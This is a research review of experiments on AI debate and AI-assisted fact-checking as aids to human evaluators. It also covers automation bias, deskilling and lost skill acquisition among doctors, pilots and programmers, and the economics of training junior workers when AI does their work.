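Early experiments with debate gave encouraging results under particular conditions. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises them. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues let debaters read a text that the judge couldn't see, and found that judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser. Akbir Khan and colleagues extended this work in 2024 and found that debates between stronger models also helped weaker judges, and that making debaters more persuasive improved the verdicts. When judges had a single adviser instead, more capable advisers made them less accurate. Two earlier experiments with short debates had found no benefit, and in later work without a hidden text, debate gave judges no consistent advantage over answering directly.

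Evaluators often already have opinions on the subject. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views of the disease and half were sceptical. Each person gave an initial verdict, questioned either two opposing AI debaters or a single AI adviser, and then gave a final verdict. The adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time.

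| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate helped both groups by about 7 points. The adviser harmed people with mainstream views the most. They abandoned 36% of their initially correct answers, compared with 13% after a debate. When a mistaken adviser contradicted people who had been right, they switched to the wrong answer about half the time. Some of the gain from debate may have come from the sources the debaters cited rather than from their argument.

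Carro and colleagues ran a larger test with 507 people and a stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5. The topics were developments in science and technology that the public knows little about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half the participants began with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it, but changed little with a single adviser (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

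People's accuracy after the debate is less impressive than the gain, because with two possible answers, tossing a coin would have raised it from 41% to 50%. In a parallel condition, people asked about a related claim after the debate scored 58.4%, and the test could not rule out guessing. Combining several people's verdicts worked better. With votes weighted by confidence, groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, but discussing the question together after the debate added nothing.

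AI judges responded less consistently. After reading the debates, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% accuracy, while Claude Sonnet 4 appeared to get worse, falling from 85.3% to 79.0%. Both were far more accurate before the debates than people were after them, but this comparison puts people at a disadvantage because the researchers had recruited so many with false beliefs.

Neither experiment compared debate with asking the model for its own answer. The adviser they compared it with argued for a false answer half the time, so it was easy to outperform. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges using a method like debate had outperformed human judges who simply read a leading model's own answer.

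### Evidence without a verdict

In Google DeepMind's experiments, a team of people and AI did beat the AI alone. Jain and colleagues call this field amplified oversight rather than scalable oversight, because "scalable" can also mean just getting through a large number of outputs. People recruited online judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. An AI checker did the same by splitting each sentence into claims, searching the web, selecting quotations, reasoning about each claim and giving a verdict. It repeated this 50 times per sentence, and its confidence was the share of runs that reached the most common verdict.

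On 1,918 sentences, the checker was right 87.7% of the time, individual people 75.1%, and their majority verdict 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the checker's confidence was 62% or lower, the majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time and the checker only 60.5%. Using the majority verdict for those sentences and the checker for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then gave people different parts of the checker's work on the difficult sentences.

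- **Everything, including reasoning and verdicts.** When the checker was right, people were right 84% to 86% of the time, up from 71.3% without help. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people without help.
- **Search results and quotations only.** People improved from 71.3% to 79.3% when the checker was right. When it was wrong, they scored 64.0%, against 61.5% without help, so its mistakes did not mislead them.
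- **Two opposing cases, as in a debate.** This made no measurable difference. There was twice as much text as in any other version, so people may have ignored it.

Only the second version raised average accuracy by more than chance could explain, from 69.3% to 73.3%. The checker did the searching, which takes time, and left the conclusion to people. With more people judging each sentence this way, the combined system reached 91.3%. Practice probably explains part of that gain, because people from earlier rounds could take part again.

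With practice, people working without help were right 82.7% of the time in a further round, up from 75.1%. The quotations no longer helped them, and seeing the checker's reasoning, verdicts and confidence made their judgments less accurate. Developers need to retest any form of help over time, because people may stop benefiting from it as they improve.

The design also leaves many errors uncorrected. The checker made about 236 mistakes and, by arithmetic, about 125 of them were on sentences where it was confident and no person looked. Even if people had judged the other 280 sentences perfectly, 6.5% of all the verdicts would still have been wrong.

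### The skill that remains necessary

These experiments provide little evidence about how much experts gain from help, because nearly all of them recruited non-experts. Jain and colleagues found that practised people gained less than beginners. In the debates run by Carro and colleagues, people who were less confident beforehand gained about 4 points more than the others, but this difference could be due to chance. Neither result suggests that help makes skill more valuable, but they also don't show that an unskilled person with help can match an expert.

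Help changes what an evaluator has to know. The layperson with the critique doesn't need to remember the negligence rule, but she still has to find the version of the statute in force, see that a rule against limiting liability applies to a cap, and recognise when a confident critic has misread the statute. A law student could do that more reliably than someone who has never read a statute. Quotations likewise help only people who can tell whether the quoted passage supports the claim.

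Experts are also the only people who can tell whether the help works. Experts had to check the answers to Recchia's questions, and they judged that only about 40% of the model's research questions were likely to help a non-expert. Without the experts' answers, the freelancers' growing confidence would have looked like progress. Jain and colleagues expect such answer keys to become harder to obtain as models improve, and some moral questions may already have no agreed answer.

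Good help can therefore make up for some of the specialist knowledge an evaluator lacks, so fewer verdicts need an expert. A company could have laypeople check most liability clauses with a critic's help and pay a lawyer to recheck a random sample. It would still need the lawyer for each new model, because the model may make mistakes that the critic misses and the laypeople can't recognize.

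## How using AI affects the skill needed to check it

A lawyer who rechecks laypeople's verdicts can lose the skill to do so, and eventually someone with that skill has to replace her. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described both problems for people who supervised automated industrial plants in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation".

Bainbridge observed that engineers automated whatever they could and left operators to watch the machinery and take over when it failed. Taking over needs more skill than routine operation, because something has usually gone wrong. But operators who only watch get little practice, so their skill and knowledge of the process fade. At first, operators could cope because they had once run the process by hand, but Bainbridge warned that later generations would lack these skills. She found it ironic that the most reliable systems may need the most spending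 on training, because their operators rarely intervene.

Unlike such an operator, an evaluator judges output every day instead of waiting for an emergency, so she keeps practising part of her skill. But if a model writes all the first drafts, she stops practising drafting, and it isn't obvious how much her judgment depends on that practice.

The older operators Bainbridge describes risk losing their skill (deskilling), while their successors may never acquire it. Both groups can also be affected by automation bias, which is undue trust in a machine's suggestions. Each effect requires a different comparison to measure.

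| Effect | Who is at risk | Comparison that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Anyone who sees a machine's suggestion | The same task with a wrong suggestion and with none |
| Deskilling | People who already have the skill | Their unaided work before and after a period of using AI |
| Failure to acquire skill | Learners | Unaided tests of people who learned with AI and without it |

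### Automation bias

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested whether doctors follow a chatbot's mistakes even after training in how to use one. The 44 physicians, all from Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's suggestions. The researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three of the six cases for a randomly chosen half of the physicians. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

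Physicians given error-free AI suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given flawed suggestions scored 73.3%. Their leading diagnoses were right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. Only three of the second group's six cases contained planted errors, so the effect on those cases was probably about twice as large. If the errors didn't affect the other three cases, physicians got the leading diagnosis right in only about 62% of the cases with errors.

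The trial had no group that worked without ChatGPT, which makes this gap hard to interpret. Part of it may reflect help to the first group rather than harm to the second. If unaided physicians would also have got 62% of those cases right, the bad advice did no harm. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on doctors and AI, that the trial also can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had taken it.

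Studies that include unaided work do find harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice made people less accurate than they were without advice. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI failed to flag, their median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but it suggests that a missing warning can mislead people as much as a wrong one. If an AI critic raises no objection to a liability clause, a lawyer might therefore be less likely to notice that the clause is missing an exception.

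Experience gives some protection against wrong AI suggestions. In an experiment that Sánchez also reviews, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating.

| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
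|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most and least experienced radiologists' scores differed by less than 3 points when the AI's suggestions were right, but by 26 points when they were wrong. If a hospital used an AI product that was right 95% of the time, these figures imply that its most experienced radiologists would score about 80% and its least experienced about 77%. A manager who looked only at those averages might conclude that experience hardly matters any more.

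The experiment probably overstates how often this happens in practice, because a product that was wrong in 30% of cases wouldn't stay in use for long, and no patient's health depended on the ratings. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation of breast-imaging decisions, also found that doctors with more training were much less prone to automation bias, but it had only 20 participants. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of real patients in which software that reads electrocardiograms wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and clinicians accepted a quarter of those wrong diagnoses.

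Some of this also happens with advice from people. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert.

People also ignore good advice. In a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians worked through difficult cases with or without access to GPT-4. Those with access scored 76% and the others 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. A physician who had copied its answers would have done much better. Sánchez suggests, as an untested hypothesis, that AI helps more with scans than with diagnosis because its output on scans is easier to check. A doctor can check a mark on a scan by looking at the spot, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. If so, automation bias and the tendency to ignore good advice would have a common cause, since doctors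 who can't easily check the advice have to guess when to follow it.

### Deskilling

The best-known evidence that AI use erodes an expert's skill comes from four colonoscopy centres in Poland. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues compared how often 19 experienced doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, before and after the centres introduced software that marks suspicious spots on the screen. They counted only procedures performed without the software. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before the centres introduced it, and in 22.4% of 648 procedures in the three months after.

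According to Sánchez, the drop of 6 percentage points is statistically significant, but plausible values range from 1.6 to 10.5 points. The study was also not randomised, so differences between the patients in the two periods, the season or some other change at the centres may have affected the results.

The speed of the drop raises doubts about its cause. The later procedures took place on average about six weeks after the software arrived, and experienced doctors are unlikely to have forgotten how to recognise an adenoma in that time. They may have grown used to waiting for the software to mark a spot and searched less actively when it was off. Such a habit could develop within weeks and might disappear as quickly. Sánchez also notes that the study doesn't establish whether the doctors lost ability, changed their behaviour or were affected by changes in how the centres worked. A follow-up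 lasting a year or more, with regular periods without AI, could help to separate these explanations. Sánchez's search of four medical databases in July and August 2026 found no direct evidence on skill loss other than the Polish study.

Patients may still be better off with the software. In two randomised trials, it raised the share of patients in whom doctors found adenomas from 40.4% to 54.8% and from 20.3% to 29.1%. A doctor who always uses it may rarely need the lost skill. An evaluator who loses skill can't rely on the AI in the same way, because her job is to find its mistakes.

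Airline pilots have used automation for decades, long enough for their manual skills to fade. Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 of them fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding the next navigation step and recognising that an instrument had failed.

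An evaluator's work is more like recognising a failed instrument than holding a plane level. A lawyer might remember how to phrase a cap on liability long after she has stopped asking what the cap leaves out. But Casner and colleagues had no test results from before these pilots came to rely on automation, so the study can't show how much ability the pilots had lost. Pilots who stayed mentally engaged while the automation flew seemed to keep more of their cognitive skills, which suggests that active supervision helps.

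Skill can also disappear without anyone noticing. *Deskilling and upskilling with generative AI systems*, by Crowston and Bolici, summarises a 2023 case study by Rinta-Kahila and colleagues of a company that relied on highly automated accounting software. When the company replaced it with a less automated product, its accountants could no longer carry out one of their own processes, and the change disrupted the business. A single case can't show how common this is, and a company that never changes its software may never discover that its staff have lost a skill.

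Much of the other research cited on deskilling measures something other than people losing skill. Crowston and Bolici, for example, call any technology deskilling if it lets less skilled people do a job. Their examples include a customer-service assistant that made novices and low-skilled workers 34% more productive but hardly helped the best ones. The assistant reduced the advantage of being skilled without necessarily making anyone less skilled.

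### Failure to acquire skill

The evidence on learners is stronger because researchers can randomly assign them to learn with or without AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, did this with 52 programmers who were new to Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two small programming tasks using Trio. Half could use an AI assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write complete, correct solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on the concepts they had just used.

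The quiz tested whether participants could find errors, read code and understand the ideas behind the library. Shen and Tamkin chose these skills because people need them to supervise AI-written code. They did not test code writing, since people can easily fix syntax errors by searching or asking an AI.

Anthropic, where the research was done, reports that the group with AI averaged 50% and the group without it 67%. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. If scores are normally distributed, the paper's standardised measure of the gap means that a randomly chosen AI user would outscore a randomly chosen non-user about 30% of the time. AI users finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could be due to chance.

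The largest gap was on the debugging questions, which required participants to find and explain errors, probably because people without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this breakdown before the experiment, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result. Still, debugging is probably the skill on the quiz closest to what an evaluator of code does.

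They also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
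| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69% on the quiz, slightly more than the group without AI. That fits the idea that AI does little harm to people who use it to understand their work. But participants chose their own way of working, and curious or capable programmers may have asked better questions. The better half of the group without AI presumably also scored above its average. The people in the bottom row, who left errors to the assistant, were the slowest and did worst on the quiz, which is a reason for caution about AI-assisted checking.

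The experiment lasted about an hour and the quiz followed immediately, so the results don't show what participants would have remembered a month later. They also don't show how beginners learn to program, because more than half the participants had at least seven years' coding experience, although Anthropic calls them mostly junior. Current tools may harm learning more than a chat assistant does, because an agent that completes a whole task leaves its user with fewer reasons to read the code. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that coding agents improved productivity but harmed understanding.

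Such experiments are becoming difficult to run. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. Stricter warnings lowered the figure only to about 25%, and the team eventually switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings.

A larger study in school mathematics had a similar result. Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school practice problems, then an exam without AI. Some practised with a chatbot that worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used a version that gave hints teachers had helped prepare and was instructed not to reveal the answer. A third group had only their usual materials.

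The ordinary chatbot raised scores on the practice problems by 48%, and the version with safeguards raised them by 127%. On the exam, however, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. The safeguards removed most of this harm, but pupils who had used that version still did only about as well as those without AI, despite their much higher practice scores. Pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot also didn't think they had learned less, so surveys that ask people how AI has affected their skills may be unreliable.

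Other tutoring systems have done better. In an experiment at Harvard by Kestin and colleagues (2025), 194 physics students learned one topic from an AI tutor and another in a class based on active problem-solving. They learned about twice as much from the tutor, in less time. The researchers had designed it to follow established teaching methods and take students through each problem one step at a time. Like Shen and Tamkin, they tested learning soon after the lesson. The result is good evidence that AI can teach a subject, but a junior lawyer with a deadline usually has a tool designed to finish the memo rather than to teach.

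Completing a task with AI doesn't necessarily mean learning to do it. In *The effectiveness of large language models in medical AI research for physicians* (2025), 64 junior eye doctors tried to build a system that recognises cataracts, with little help from engineers. With ChatGPT, 87.5% completed the project, compared with 25% without it. But in a study cited by Shen and Tamkin, consultants with no technical training lost their new data-science abilities when they lost access to AI. The study compared AI to an exoskeleton, which makes its wearer stronger only while it is on.

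Learners may also acquire the wrong skill. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) calls this mis-skilling, a flawed ability that looks like real learning. It cites an experiment in which misleading AI explanations made medical students' diagnoses less accurate than having no explanation at all, and the students' confidence stopped matching their accuracy. An evaluator with this problem may be worse for a developer than an ignorant one, since she will make the same mistake consistently and see no reason to ask for help.

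*Patterns of Learner-AI Interaction and Academic Performance in an Object-Oriented Programming Course* (2026), however, found no difference between students who used AI in different ways when they were assessed without it. Heavy users in this course mostly asked for explanations and help with errors and rarely had AI generate code, which resembles the habits that went with high scores in Shen and Tamkin's experiment. But the students were not randomly assigned to these patterns, so stronger or weaker students may have preferred particular ones.

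### What engineers say about their own skills

Most of the evidence about effects over months at work is self-reported. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers that August and interviewed 53 of them. Respondents estimated that they used the company's model, Claude, in about 60% of their work. More than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work. Respondents may have understood that phrase differently, but many described checking Claude's work closely, especially when the stakes were high.

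Some of the engineers worried that they might lose the skills needed to check Claude's work. Engineers who debug a difficult problem themselves learn how the system works, partly by reading documentation and code that turn out not to matter. Several said they now did less of this because Claude took them straight to the problem. The survey found that 55% used Claude for debugging every day, and debugging was where Shen and Tamkin's AI users fell furthest behind. Anthropic calls this a "paradox of supervision", because supervising Claude takes the coding skills that relying on it may erode. One engineer worried more about losing the ability to use AI safely than about losing the ability to code alone.

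A senior engineer said he could judge Claude's answers because he had learned to program the hard way, and that he would be more worried if he were starting out. Bainbridge made a similar point about the first generation of operators. A security engineer said Claude had proposed a clever but dangerous solution, of the kind a very talented junior might suggest, and that it took experience to see the danger.

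Some staff, however, said they learned faster because they could try out more ideas, and many were working in areas they would once have avoided. A few did some tasks without Claude to stay in practice.

The respondents work for the company that makes Claude, and their answers weren't anonymous. People with strong opinions may also have been more likely to respond. The respondents were using models from mid-2025, so they can probably delegate more now.

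Engineers elsewhere give similarly mixed accounts. Those in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) also describe moving from writing code to supervising it, and some say AI has helped them understand unfamiliar code faster. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), developers said that with AI they less often stepped through code with a debugger or reached deep concentration, and more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do. Yet they reported almost no change in finding and fixing bugs or in solving hard problems independently. They may have kept the skills that matter, or they may not have noticed a loss, like the Turkish pupils.

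### Skills that may no longer be worth keeping

A skill can fade because people no longer need it. Several of Anthropic's engineers compared the current change to earlier ones, when new programming languages took over tasks such as managing a computer's memory. Most programmers lost their detailed understanding of those tasks, and few regret it. One engineer admitted to getting worse at software engineering but said the skills "could come back if they ever needed to". Another thought that worrying about getting rusty assumed programming would return to how it used to be.

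The comparison works only if the new tools are as dependable as the old ones. A programmer can forget how memory works because the tools that manage it almost never make a mistake she has to find. Most of the staff Anthropic surveyed in 2025 said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work, so they weren't yet treating Claude as that dependable. The argument becomes stronger as models improve, but the remaining errors are also likely to be the hardest to find.

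It also matters which part of a skill fades. A lawyer who forgets the standard wording of a liability clause can look it up or have a model supply it, but if she forgets that the clause needs an exception for negligence, she won't know to look for one.

AI can make some skills more valuable. Crowston and Bolici describe a credit-card company where an AI system made the first calls and passed interested customers on to human sales agents. The best agents were then 2.8 times as likely to make a sale as the weakest, because the remaining conversations were the ones that took skill. Crowston and Bolici also treat evaluating AI output as a distinct skill that people can develop through practice and that depends on knowing the subject.

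### How little research measures checking itself

Few studies measure how well people evaluate AI output, and none of the studies above measures it in the same people before and after months of using AI. The automation bias experiments test whether people catch errors on a single occasion. The colonoscopy and pilot studies test whether experts can do the work without automation. Shen and Tamkin's quiz tests whether people have the knowledge needed to check AI output, and its debugging questions are the closest to actual checking. Tsim and colleagues cite two studies that found that people who relied more on AI detected fewer of its errors but were just as confident. Error detection is the right thing to measure, but people who are bad at spotting errors may rely on AI more in the first place.

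The missing evidence could show that checking skill is improving or declining, because the amount people practice checking is changing too. One engineer at Anthropic estimated that at least 70% of the job had become reviewing and revising code instead of writing it. Someone who reads that much code critically might get better at reviewing it while getting worse at writing it. But developers in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* said they reviewed fewer pull requests when they worked with AI. At the software company that He and colleagues followed, the share of changes that received any human review fell, even though each reviewer's load doubled. Reviewers who approve more changes with fewer comments may be getting little practice at finding problems.

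## Where future evaluators get their skill

Professionals have mostly learned to find problems in other people's work by having senior colleagues correct their own. Suppose a first-year lawyer reviews a hundred supply contracts, and a senior colleague rereads each one before it goes to the client. In the fourth contract, the junior approves a cap on liability that has no exception for negligence. The senior marks the clause and explains the rule, and the junior looks for the exception in the remaining contracts.

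When a junior lawyer makes a mistake on a contract clause, the senior lawyer reviewing her work catches it before it does harm. She gets the correction within days, whereas a court case that would test the clause may never happen. She also sees a lot of bad drafting, some of it her own, and learns to recognize defects. But the client is paying for reviewed contracts, and her training is a by-product. A firm that has a model review the contracts instead saves money and may not notice that it has stopped training anyone.

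### Who pays for a junior's training

Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, by the economist Luis Garicano, starts from Gary Becker's observation that firms don't want to pay for skills that employees can take to a rival. Law firms get around this by charging clients for juniors' work, at $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract review, so the training pays for itself before the junior can leave.

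In a hypothetical example, ten law firms each take on one junior lawyer for three years. Each junior costs her firm $100,000 a year in pay and $60,000 in senior colleagues' time. While clients pay $180,000 a year for her contract review, the firm makes a profit of $20,000 a year, so it has reason to train her even if she leaves as soon as she is trained. Then a model takes over the review, and her remaining work brings in only $60,000 a year. Training her now costs the firm a net $100,000 a year, or $300,000 over the three years.

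Once she is trained, whichever firm employs her will earn $400,000 more from her work over her career than it pays her. She has a 50% chance of staying where she trained. If she leaves, she is equally likely to join any of the other nine firms.

| | Expected gain from trained lawyers | Cost of training | Net result per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten firms train | $400,000 | $300,000 | $100,000 |
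| One firm stops: that firm | $200,000 | $0 | $200,000 |
| One firm stops: each of the others | $378,000 | $300,000 | $78,000 |
| No firm trains | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Each of the ten firms is $100,000 better off if it stops training, whatever the others do. But if all ten stop, each loses the $100,000 it would have made if they had all continued.

The arrangement could work if the junior took no pay, since the $60,000 she brings in would cover her supervision. Few people can afford to go three years without pay, and she couldn't use her future skill as collateral for a loan.

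### Employment of young workers

Payroll records show that firms are employing fewer young people in jobs where AI can do the largest share of the work. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed a fixed group of US firms from January 2021 to June 2026, using payroll company ADP's records of 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. It ranked occupations by how much of the work language models could do.

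Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, while employment in other occupations rose by about 10%. Young people's employment in exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other occupations (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment at the firms studied grew by about 6%.

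The gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, rather than from more of them leaving or losing their jobs. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly have AI do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where they mostly use it to support their own work. We would expect this pattern if firms were handing junior work to AI, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused it. Part of the gap opened before ChatGPT was released. The gap also shrinks when they account for occupations' education requirements, and is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys.

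Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum compared firms instead of occupations, counting a firm as an AI adopter if it advertised for people to integrate generative AI into its work. Garicano (2025), in *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy*, summarises their finding that junior employment at adopters fell, mainly because hiring slowed, while promotions of existing staff rose. Firms that adopt AI may differ from others in ways that also affect hiring, so this comparison doesn't establish the cause either.

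Critics have proposed other explanations. Fortune reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked.

Remote work is a more serious rival explanation for the fall in junior hiring. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. The occupations most exposed to AI are mostly ones that people can do from home, with a rank correlation of 0.77 between the two measures. Software developers and management consultants are near the top of both rankings, and electricians and janitors are near the bottom. When Lambert and Schindler looked at each measure separately, a large difference between occupations (two standard deviations) predicted a fall of about 5 percentage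 points in juniors' share of new hires by 2025. When they looked at both together, the effect of remote work remained and the effect of AI shrank sharply, often to a level that chance could explain.

The timing supports those who blame remote work, rather than AI, for the decline in junior hiring. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* reports that juniors' share of hiring began to fall in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work not AI may be hurting young* (2026) reports that new workers in jobs suited to remote work earned less than others, while exposure to AI had no consistent negative effect on pay.

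Lambert and Schindler explain the link with a formula for what a junior is worth to a firm. Slightly simplified, it is

(output − wage + λ · value of a senior) / (r + λ + δ)

Here output is what the junior adds minus the senior time she takes up, λ is the rate at which juniors become seniors, δ is the rate at which they leave, and r is the discount rate. Remote work lowers output by taking up more of the senior's time, and it lowers λ by slowing learning. The paper applies the formula only to remote work, but AI that does a junior's routine tasks would also reduce her output. A firm affected by both would have two reasons to stop hiring juniors.

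The two teams have not resolved their disagreement. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the gap they found persists when they control for remote work, and that by November 2022 the exposed occupations had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position, so the later decline took them below it. They measure how many young people firms employ, whereas Lambert and Schindler measure juniors' share of hiring, and only up to 2025. In Built In's *Remote Work May Be a Bigger Threat to New Grads Than AI*, Nick Bloom, a Stanford economist who studies remote work, also cautions against confusing the effects of the COVID lockdown with those of longer-run remote work.

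Whether the cause is remote work or AI, fewer young people are getting the jobs in which they would have learned to check work. If remote work is the cause, companies can learn to supervise juniors from a distance, and better AI need not make these jobs scarcer. If AI is the cause, they will probably become scarcer as models improve.

### Interviews in South Korea

Employment figures can't show what juniors used to learn from the missing work. For *Who Will Become the Next Senior* (2026), Yu and Moon of Seoul National University asked about this in March 2026 interviews with six senior software engineers and eight students or recent graduates in South Korea.

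One start-up founder dismissed many of his junior engineers in the second half of 2025 and noticed no effect on productivity. He doubted that a junior could do anything better than a 100,000-won (under $100) subscription to Claude. Yet he thought he had got where he was by starting as a part-time developer, writing code to order, debugging it every day and testing whatever came back. He said his generation could judge AI output because of its long experience but the next generation would not be able to, and he asked who would become the next senior.

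Another engineer observed that generating code had come to take very little effort, while verifying it still took a great deal. A third said that knowing how work should not be done makes someone senior, and that juniors can't learn this without seeing bad examples. One of the students said, "I don't know what not to do."

The students' accounts of university resemble the example of the ten law firms. One student had wanted to work through assignments alone and make mistakes, but gave up because everyone else was using ChatGPT and getting nearly perfect scores. He felt he had learned much more in a course where AI couldn't do the assignments than in another where, he said, he had mainly got better at using ChatGPT. He got the same grade in both, so an employer who saw only his grades could not tell in which course he had learned more.

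Not every workplace had changed in this way. An engineer at a large company said that juniors there still did much the same work and learned much the same things, with AI as an addition. Yu and Moon suggest that formal training programmes may protect junior work at large companies. One team elsewhere had designed its own programme, in which a newcomer finds something as small as a missing full stop in a live product, corrects it, and takes the change through review and release. The product hardly benefits, but the newcomer learns how the whole process works and gets less guidance on later tasks.

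These interviews describe how junior training might be disappearing, but they can't show how common this is. Yu and Moon found the participants through their own contacts, in a country where large technology companies had mostly stopped recruiting graduates in groups. None of the eight younger participants had joined the workforce, so the evidence about junior jobs comes from seniors. The seniors' memories are also uncertain evidence that menial work taught them. One credited both the minor tasks he did without complaint and the tutorials he found himself.

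### When training stops paying

In *Training in the Age of AI*, the economists Garicano and Rayo model what could happen if AI takes over junior work. Their model has one senior and one trainee. They assume the trainee can't afford lessons and can't credibly promise to pay for them later, so she exchanges her labour for training by producing more than she earns.

*Are Apprentices an Endangered Species* (Kim, 2026) uses a law firm to illustrate two ways AI affects this bargain. AI does the basic work, so a junior associate has to start at a higher level to be useful. She finishes her training sooner, which leaves the partners less time to profit from her work. But AI also makes a fully trained associate more productive, so she has more to learn and the firm has more to sell.

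*Training in the Age of AI* defines the expertise leverage ratio as the output of a fully trained person divided by that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above Euler's number e, about 2.72, training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as it was before AI. Suppose an hour of the expert's work is worth $600 and an hour of the novice's is worth $200. The ratio is 3, so the guarantee applies. If better AI raises the novice's figure to $300 and leaves the expert's unchanged, the ratio falls to 2 and the guarantee no longer applies.

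A simplified version of the problem shows where e comes from. Suppose the trainee earns nothing until her training ends after T years, when her work will be worth X a year. She can leave at any time and earn what her current skill is worth, so the senior must teach slowly enough to make staying worthwhile. With a discount rate of r, the most he can have taught her by time t is a skill worth X · exp(−r(T − t)) a year. Discounted to the start of training, her work is then worth X · exp(−rT) to him in every year, or in total

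T · X · exp(−rT)

This is largest when T is 1/r, in which case she starts with a skill worth X/e. AI that can do only work worth less than that doesn't affect the arrangement. If AI can do more, she has to start at a higher level, and the senior has less left to teach. In this version, his profit is only 6% below its maximum when the ratio is 2, but 59% below it when the ratio is 1.2. Training could thus survive for some time below the threshold and then lose its value quickly.

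The threshold is derived from the model, but the model doesn't predict which side of it a profession will be on. That depends on whether AI improves faster at junior work or at helping experts, and a firm would have to measure both.

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) extends the analysis to a whole economy. In its model, people are novices in one period and experts in the next. Each novice works for one expert and becomes exactly as skilled as that expert. Novices compete to work for the best experts, but as in Garicano and Rayo's model, they have no savings and can't borrow against future earnings, so the most they can offer is to work for nothing.

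Suppose expert A has a skill of 10 and expert B a skill of 6, and each needs four novices for a project. The next generation's average skill will be 8. Machines then take over half the routine tasks, so each project needs only two novices. The other four go to experts C and D, who each have a skill of 4 and previously couldn't afford novices. There are now four projects instead of two, so output rises at once, and all eight novices still have jobs. But the next generation's average skill falls to 6.

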